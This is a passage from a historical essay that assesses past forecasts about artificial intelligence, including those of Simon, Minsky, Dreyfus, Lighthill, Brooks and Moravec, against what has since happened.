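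Its weakness was that possibilities multiply with every step. If a program has b options at each step and the solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ sequences to consider. Good heuristics can lower b, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with d.

| Steps in the solution | Chains with 10 options per step | Chains with 3 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 59,049 |
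| 20 | 100 billion billion | About 3.5 billion |
| 30 | A million million billion billion | About 206 trillion |

A program that cuts the options at each step from ten to three looks impressive on a ten-step problem, because it has 59,049 chains to search instead of 10 billion. On a thirty-step problem, it again has too many to search. Faster computers help less than one might expect, since a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further with ten options, or about six with three. The Logic Theorist ran into this problem. According to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, it succeeded with a few simple theorems, but its searches rapidly became far too slow.

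This kind of search eventually succeeded at chess because a program does not have to search to the end of the game. It can stop after a certain number of moves and estimate who is winning, for example by counting pieces. Few other problems allow such an easy estimate. There is often no simple way to tell whether a half-finished proof is one step from success or will never work.

GPS had a second weakness, which was that it needed an exact goal to measure its progress against. In the talk, Simon called a problem well-structured if people can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with known, practical methods. He called all other problems ill-structured and gave three possible reasons: the important variables are words or symbols, the goal is vague, or nobody has a practical procedure for solving the problem. Proving a theorem in logic is ill-structured for the first and third reasons,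 but its goal is exact. Simon's own example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no exact goal, because the executive cannot write down in advance what a good policy would look like. Simon had evidence that computers could make headway on some ill-structured problems, and he generalized from it to the rest.

Many of his colleagues also overgeneralized from chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought, and expected the same principles to work everywhere else. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else of interest.

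GPS shaped AI research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. But American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that GPS's creators gave it up as overambitious in 1967, the deadline for Simon's predictions. Newell spent much of his later career trying to overcome the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). The computer scientist Danny Hillis, whom Muehlhauser also cites, found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked these methods as early as 1965.

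### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most quoted forecast in a 1960 essay on the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do," which put the deadline at 1980. The line appeared again in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and most people who quote it count the twenty years from there. Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed forecasts, dates the forecast to 1965 and its deadline to 1985. American Heritage places the remark around 1967, and *The Logic Theorist and its children* puts it in the late 1960s.

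Those who quote the line also tend to leave out what comes next, where Simon used the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain which jobs he expected people to keep. He expected that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the economy would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the machines were better at both jobs. An hour of computer time spent on dictation is an hour not spent on arithmetic, where the computer's lead is greater.

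On this reasoning, Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough or unpredictable ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He expected more people to maintain and design systems, and "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". Langlois thinks this part of the essay has held up remarkably well.

Simon did not expect automation to ruin workers. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), he argued in his 1965 book that new technology will not lower the wages of all workers, and should raise average wages if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon defended the book against the economist Robert Heilbroner. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farming and manufacturing, but denied that they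 had, on balance, driven workers out of the labour market.

Muehlhauser concludes from the passage on comparative advantage that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. This seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage concerns which jobs people will do, and it applies even if machines are better at every job, as the bookkeepers and stenographers show. Simon also distinguished what machines could do from which jobs people would keep, introducing his claim about "any work" with "technologically" and his claim about people's jobs with "economically".

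Other passages in the same essay, which Langlois quotes, make the stronger reading hard to avoid. Simon predicted that in much less than twenty-five years people would have the technical capability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" with machines. He also thought that machines would soon duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information, and that it would be surprising if this took more than a decade. He expected eyes, hands and legs to take much longer. The context shows that Simon did not predict a world without jobs, but his dates were wrong. By 1970 no machine could duplicate the brain's problem solving, and by 1980 or 1985 none could do every kind of work that a person can do.

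### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had done so. But he said only that machines "may" surpass us, so his statement was optimistic but not quite a forecast that could be proved wrong.

Minsky's comments in a panel discussion the same year, which Muehlhauser also reproduces, are more revealing. Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He therefore thought that the necessary hardware might already exist and that mostly the right program was missing. By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also offered to bet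 that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Six years later Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then computers could beat the world chess champion and configure orders for other computers, but much human intellectual work remained beyond them. Minsky had lost his confidence well before then. American Heritage quotes him in 1982 calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

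This forecast clearly failed. American Heritage embellishes it with an unsourced remark that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". That version would move the deadline up to about 1977 and turn a forecast about solving a scientific problem into one about machines that despise people.

### The disputed Life quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by Brad Darrach that Life published in November 1970. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach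 reported that other researchers thought this schedule a little wishful, and that many of them asked for fifteen years instead.

If Minsky said it, he was wrong by decades, because the deadline passed in 1978. The quotation also combines a very short timeline with something close to Good's intelligence explosion, so it suits critics who want to connect failed forecasts with fears of runaway machines. Armstrong and colleagues use the Life article as their example of predictions that AI is "just around the corner", and do not mention there that anyone disputes the quotation.

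Minsky disputed the quotation, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence, starting with two histories of AI. Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky vehemently denied having made the statement when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck reported that Minsky had written a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

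The researchers who worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford, also had complaints about the article. One of them, Bert Raphael, had spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that Darrach had described Shakey hurrying from office to office, though the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

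Anyone can check some of Darrach's other mistakes. He misspelled the name of the robot Shakey throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". According to Crevier, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach claimed that with the right equipment and basic instructions it could travel the moon for months without guidance from Earth and lay planks across crevices.

This evidence makes the quotation doubtful, but it does not prove that Darrach invented it. Minsky had a good reason to disown an embarrassing forecast, and his 1997 interview came 27 years after the article. Muehlhauser never found the letter or rebuttal, and ended by asking whether anyone had a copy. Without it, nobody can tell whether Minsky denied saying anything of the kind or objected to the way Darrach had reported it. Raphael could say what happened at Stanford, but Minsky worked at MIT. A reporter who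 gets Turing's first name wrong may still record an interview correctly, but one who describes a demonstration that never took place deserves much less trust.

Minsky's other statements are also mixed. Three years earlier he had allowed a generation for the same achievement, and nothing obvious had happened since to justify a much shorter forecast. But such short timelines were conceivable in his circle. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

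In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that he had really agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy dates from 1977. Both men may have already believed it in 1970, or they may have come to believe it because of the disappointments that followed. Minsky's 1967 forecast suggests that he, at least, came to believe it later.

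### Which misses are solid

The best evidence against early AI forecasters is Simon's 1960 essay and Minsky's 1967 statement. Both men published these forecasts themselves, predicted machines with close to the full range of human ability, and were wrong by decades. The Life quotation adds no reliable evidence, so critics lose little by leaving it out.

Simon's chess prediction was just as clearly late, but it concerned a single game. Boys Who Cried AI wrongly labels it a forecast of AGI, although that label would have surprised researchers who thought chess was the key to all intelligence less than it surprises people now. The theorem prediction was also late. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to be strong evidence for either side.

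Simon and Minsky were also atypical of their field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Pierce was not persuaded in 1961, and in the first survey of computer scientists on the question, in 1972, many expected it to take more than fifty years. People remember Simon and Minsky because they were eminent and gave dates. Neither man offered them as a warning, and Simon's essay, at least, was cheerful about what the machines would do for the people working alongside them.

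## Dreyfus, Lighthill and Brooks: forecasts of slow progress

While Simon and Minsky promised thinking machines within a generation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted in 1965 that AI research would soon stall. An American committee in 1966 and the British mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 reached similar conclusions, and governments cut funding in response. Since 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated forecasts of slow progress and scored them himself. These sceptics judged the methods of their day more accurately than the optimists did, but some were just as wrong about what computers could ever do.

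### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Dreyfus was a philosopher from outside computing. According to Brey (2001), his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that wanted a philosopher to evaluate its new AI programme. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI to alchemy. Newell and Simon, who led the RAND programme, criticised the report vigorously.

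Dreyfus found that early success in game playing, problem solving and translation was followed by optimistic claims and then by unexpected difficulties. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, but it lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems from school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of the field's pioneers now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". Work on pattern recognition had started late and stalled without any easy early successes.

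Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Taking an early success as the first step towards the goal became known as the first-step fallacy. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 Fortune article that used the phrase and said researchers had been stopped at the second step by the combinatorial explosion, the multiplying possibilities that had overwhelmed the Logic Theorist.

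### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus argued that people avoid this explosion by using three abilities that the programs of the time did not have.

He called the first **fringe consciousness**, an awareness of things outside the centre of attention. Simon had recorded a chess player who said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then began to work through possible moves. There was good evidence that players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so this one had probably not checked every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that cues from the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the undefended piece, whereas a program had to list its options and examine them.

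The second was **telling the essential from the accidental**. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a program that planned its way through logic problems by ignoring minor changes to a formula and solving a simpler version first. But the programmers had already sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight. A second program could do the sorting only if somebody told it what counted as essential, and a third program written to supply that information would need the same help, and so on without end.

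**Ambiguity tolerance**, the third, is the ability to settle what something means only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus borrowed his best example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a computer an encyclopedia of all such facts was absurd. Dreyfus added that even if a machine had one, it could not search it for the fact it needed.

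The same difficulty arises in betting on horses. A program can use a horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it leaves them out, it will sometimes miss one that decides the race.

Dreyfus gave a very good account of why hand-written rules failed. Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct "for roughly the right reasons", and Armstrong and colleagues call them astoundingly prescient for 1965. They also think that people at the time had fair grounds for doubting him, because he was a philosopher with no relevant expertise who was contradicting the experts, and the Dartmouth group's credentials suggested that it would be far more reliable.

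### Where Dreyfus went too far

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Suitable for programming | Programs already did this in 1965 |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers, basic logic | Further progress | Programs mastered them |
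| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Only limited success | Programs beat the best players and proved important theorems |
| Informal tasks | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | No program could do them | Neural networks on digital computers do all three |

Dreyfus was right about the first two areas, and for decades he seemed mostly right about the others. But he was wrong when he wrote that significant progress in those others would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

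Dreyfus accepted the objection that, because the brain is a physical object, a digital computer could in principle imitate it by solving the equations that describe it. But he replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He saw two options, writing explicit rules for thinking or simulating the brain's chemistry, and considered neither practical.

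Neural networks offered a third option. A computer running one still follows exact instructions, but they specify how to calculate and learn rather than what "pen" means. Dreyfus discussed a program that generated its own features for recognising letters, and admitted that it had partly solved one problem, but he still concluded that machine recognition was a rigid process of enumeration.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert was right about this, although his point was no defence of the programs that Dreyfus had criticised.

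Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running hand-written rules, and that other people at the time used the term just as loosely. Some passages fit this reading, such as one saying that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer rules of thumb would go. But Dreyfus also wrote that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and should think in the long run of "non-digital automata". He later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to accept this reinterpretation.

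In a later essay, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished a school of AI that manipulated symbols from one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The 1965 report would have been much stronger with this distinction, because nearly all its evidence came from the first school.

### Shannon's different kind of computer

Dreyfus credited one AI researcher, Claude Shannon, with seeing that digital computers by their nature cannot cope with real ambiguity.

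Shannon had made a weaker claim. He said in a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He also said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, given a full description of the brain, which nobody could provide.

Shannon noted that one wrong connection usually makes a computer fail, while the brain's wiring looks locally random and survives a good deal of damage. Computers of the time did one small operation after another, but many of the brain's neurons are active at once. He therefore expected that no single component of the new machine would have a simple function, and that an engineer could describe only what a group of components did together. Shannon knew of very few devices like this and thought they might be very hard to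 invent.

That is a fair description of a large neural network, in which each output depends on a great many connections and developers don't assign a function to any of them. Shannon was less right about the hardware, because the change was mostly in software. Neural networks run on digital chips, although the chips have to do many calculations at once to make the networks practical.

In 1963 Shannon wrote that simulated nerve nets would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He also considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day, he thought this problem was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. His forecast of the timeline was sound in 1963, but he gave no reason to think that such machines would be safe once they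 existed.

### ALPAC, Lighthill and the first AI winter

Dreyfus had little effect on funding, but two official reports affected it greatly. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on whether machine translation was worth what American agencies were spending on it. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had teased Minsky about his bets five years earlier. The committee compared machines with human translators and found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". As a result, the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser cites.

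ALPAC's forecast was correct, partly because it covered only the near future. Bar-Hillel had gone further in 1960, calling high-quality automatic translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He said that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", but today's language models routinely do.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. His 1973 report divided it into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a bridge between the two, mostly work on general-purpose robots. He saw value in the first two areas but thought the bridge had achieved little, which he blamed on the combinatorial explosion. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities and did not restore it until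 the 1980s.

Lighthill was right about the search methods of 1973. His doubts about a general science of machine intelligence have held up poorly, because neural networks with similar designs now recognise images, translate and write software. His report may also have helped cause the slow progress it predicted. Countries that stop funding research usually make less progress, so Britain's slow progress after 1973 is poor evidence that the field had reached a natural limit.

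Funding for neural network research of any kind also dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple networks could not do certain things. The proofs were correct but did not cover everything that larger networks with more layers could do. Papert had accused Dreyfus of treating the limits of one approach as the limits of all, and readers of the book Papert wrote with Minsky seem to have made much the same mistake.

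Some histories date the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and confidence, from about 1973, when the American military's research agency also cut its spending on AI. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The term "AI winter" came from people in the field who were worried about its future. At a panel in 1984, when companies were rushing to buy AI programs, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter".

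### Brooks's scorecard

Most of these sceptics gave no dates, which makes their forecasts hard to score, but Rodney Brooks dated his. He has worked in AI since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He mostly predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In other cases he predicted that it would happen by a certain year, or not before 2050.

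In July 2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), which left 19 open. He counted six as correct and admitted that he had been too optimistic in the seventh, which predicted that suborbital tourist flights would take place more than once a week by 2026. The table shows some of his forecasts about cars and AI.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | What has happened |
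|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
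| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a big city | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In use in 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

Brooks's forecasts were far more accurate than the car industry's. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reviewed 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had.

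Brooks's own score looks better than it should, though, because a "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct however late the event is. He said electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of sales before 2027, and he will be right even if they take until 2060. He acknowledges this, calling the forecast solid but also "probably wildly optimistic". Such forecasts can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, so the cases where that may have happened deserve the closest look.

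The clearest case is the driverless taxi. Brooks conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected before 2032. He does not count this as a miss, because people at Waymo sometimes send instructions to the cars and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He has a point, since companies had promised cars that needed no such help. During a power cut in December 2025, stationary Waymos blocked intersections across the city while they waited for human confirmation at dark traffic lights. But his prediction was about a taxi service, and passengers now get one with no driver in the car, so it is fairer to call this at least a partial miss. Fortune reported more than half a million rides a week in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026).

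Brooks also counts large language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he had predicted. He admits that he did not know what it would be, but he was right about the year and right that somebody had already published the key idea. However, language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work shows, so he was wrong to expect that AI would have to move on to something else.

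Some of what he wrote about language models in January 2026 already looks dated. He said they produce something that "sounds like an answer" rather than answering questions, and recalled how ChatGPT had once invented programming commands for him. Models still make things up, but during 2026 they also wrote original mathematical proofs that software could check step by step. In "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called one of these proofs the most important result of the year so far in his field.

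Home robots had progressed less than Brooks had expected. He noted that a child of three or four can walk through a cluttered house and manage a single step, and said he had seen no home robot do this, even in a laboratory.

In August 2026, Brooks explained why he expects delays. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) separates research, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy. Ideas usually take 10 to 20 years to become solid demonstrations, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image recognition until 2012, and people declared them dead many times in between. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years.

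When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had also made. The evidence is more mixed. OpenAI (September 2026), in "DevDay 2026 Recap", reported 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Brooks could fairly answer that asking a chatbot for advice is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. His 20-year rule may still hold for rebuilding businesses, but it clearly does not hold for use by the public.

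### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell looked for the reasoning errors behind overconfident forecasts in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and found four:

1. People assume that success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. This is Dreyfus's man in the tree.
2. They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and that what is hard for people will be hard for machines.
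3. They describe programs with words such as "learn" and "understand", and then believe the words. Mitchell took her name for this, "wishful mnemonics", from McDermott.
4. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

The second claim has held up best. AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while home robots still have trouble climbing stairs. The fourth claim has held up worst, since the systems that write those proofs have no bodies. A body may still matter, though, for the common sense that Brooks wants in a robot that cares for people.

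Events since 2021 have also made the first argument harder to apply. Language models began with the narrow task of predicting the next word of a text. Developers made them larger and trained them further, and the models became able to translate, write programs and do mathematics. In this case, an early success was a step towards much broader ability. Dreyfus and Mitchell were right that nobody should assume this in advance, but critics should not assume the opposite either. Both claims need evidence of how the method performs on harder problems.

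The sceptics did well when they had evidence from actual machines. Dreyfus could point to computer chess games, and ALPAC to machine translations. Brooks's forecasts of slow deployment have mostly held because he knows how much work it takes to build, repair and supervise machines. Bar-Hillel had no comparable evidence for his claims about every imaginable program, nor did Dreyfus for his claims about every digital computer.

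Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy allows for this, because the alchemists' goal was possible even though their method was wrong. He pointed out that "three hundred years later we did get gold from lead", once scientists had stopped working as alchemists and begun to study the nucleus.

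## Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg: forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the failures of early AI on computers that he reckoned were up to a million times too slow, whereas Dreyfus blamed its methods. If Moravec was right, forecasters could estimate the computing power of a human brain and work out when an affordable machine would match it. He did this from the 1970s onwards. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg also based their forecasts on the growth in computing power. The best-known dates from these forecasters fall between 2023 and 2040, so only a few have passed.

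### The formula

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second the brain performs.
2. Find out how many a computer at a chosen price performs now.
3. Assume a time in which that number doubles.
4. Count the doublings needed to reach the brain's figure, and convert them into years.

As a formula:

year = start year + doubling time × log₂(brain power ÷ current power)

The log₂ term is the number of doublings. For example, log₂ of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

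In 1998 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) operations a second. A very good desktop computer of the time performed about 10⁹, so computers had to become 100,000 times as powerful to match the brain, which takes about 16.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, they would reach that level in 25 years, in 2023.

If the brain is 100 times as powerful as estimated, computers need another 6.6 doublings, which delays this date by only ten years. The date depends just as much on the doubling time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table shows what each pace implies, starting from 10⁹ operations a second in 1998.

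| Brain's operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. He knew from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

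This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that a program can copy what a group of neurons achieves without simulating each one. Moravec admitted that his figure allowed only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which was probably too few for a simulation.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, it did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate.

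His own figure also kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that hundredfold rise adds ten years to the forecast, although faster progress in hardware offset part of that delay.

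Other experts disagreed far more widely. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described a workshop held the year before on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing those gaps would take 15 and 50 years respectively.

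### Moravec's dates

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that engineers could close the gap between machines and people in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". The forecast depended on somebody spending billions of dollars to connect about a million microprocessors, which nobody did. He later called the proposal implausible. In the preface to his 1998 book, he recounted that his estimate had changed from ten years in 1978 to forty in 1988, and was still forty in 1998.

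Moravec's 1988 forecast, in his book *Mind Children*, was about hardware. He calculated that if the trend continued, 10¹³ operations a second would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. The forecast is often misread, and *Timeline of AI timelines* makes it look as if he expected human-level AI in 2010 by listing it as a prediction for that year.

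The supercomputer Moravec had forecast arrived early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their combined speed at over 10¹³ operations a second, which was enough for a human mind by his 1988 estimate. By then he had raised the estimate tenfold, and supercomputers soon passed that as well, but nobody knew how to program a human mind.

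Moravec allowed some extra time for the rest. In a 1998 article, he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also wrote that "at the present pace" it would take 30 or 40 years to close a millionfold gap. That gap is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the yearly doubling he had just reported. He seems to have assumed, without saying so, that progress would slow down.

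The deadline for the home computer forecast is more than three years away. Graphics cards costing around $1,000 already exceed 10¹⁴ operations a second on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, but not on general-purpose programs, which are closer to what Moravec had in mind.

Moravec's forecasts for robots did worse. He correctly predicted that small vacuum-cleaning robots would reach the mass market by 2005, but he also expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought they would need 5 billion instructions a second. Legg (2009) reported in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that at the end of 2009 a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ calculations a second, roughly 2,000 times as many. The robots did not arrive by 2010, so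 slow computers cannot have been the only obstacle.

Moravec did better at predicting the order in which machines would acquire abilities. He imagined computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. It had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. Theorem proving did come before household movement. Social interaction proved easier than he expected, at least in writing, where chatbots now converse fluently.

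### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for algorithms. John McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor at Stanford, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed new theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec replied that faster computers would help people find the theory by letting them try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. He compared this with flight, where inventors learned most about aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough to lift a clumsy aeroplane. AI researchers had not had comparable computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

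If Moravec was right that early researchers were trying to match a brain with the computing power of an insect, the failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky are weaker evidence about the prospects of AI than they seem. The later history of neural networks partly supports him. Legg reported in 2009 that graphics cards had made one kind of network about 100 times faster to train, three years before neural networks became the leading method for image recognition. Researchers still had to invent the network designs behind today's language models, so McCarthy was partly right too.

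The formula also omits training, because it estimates only the computing power needed to run a finished mind. By 2023, a single training run for a leading model could take more than 10²⁵ operations. A computer as powerful as Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Training also requires enormous amounts of data, much of it text that people happened to put on the internet.

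Moravec anticipated some of this. He expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot. If developers must wait until the training computer costs as little as he wanted the robot's brain to cost, the thousandfold increase in computing power adds 15 years to the forecast date.

He made another mistake, but this one pushed his date later. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to create "one ersatz-human" when real people were so plentiful, so he based his date on when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. But a company that trains a model once can sell copies of it to millions of customers, which justifies a far larger budget. Spending $10 million instead of $1,000 buys about 10,000 times the power, which moves the date 20 years earlier.

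These errors partly cancelled out, which is one reason such a crude formula pointed to the 2020s, the decade in which AI systems became able to write software and prove major theorems. Another reason is that the forecast date depends on the logarithm of computing power, so even a hundredfold error moves the date by only ten years. The method still deserves some credit, because a lack of computing power had been holding the field back.

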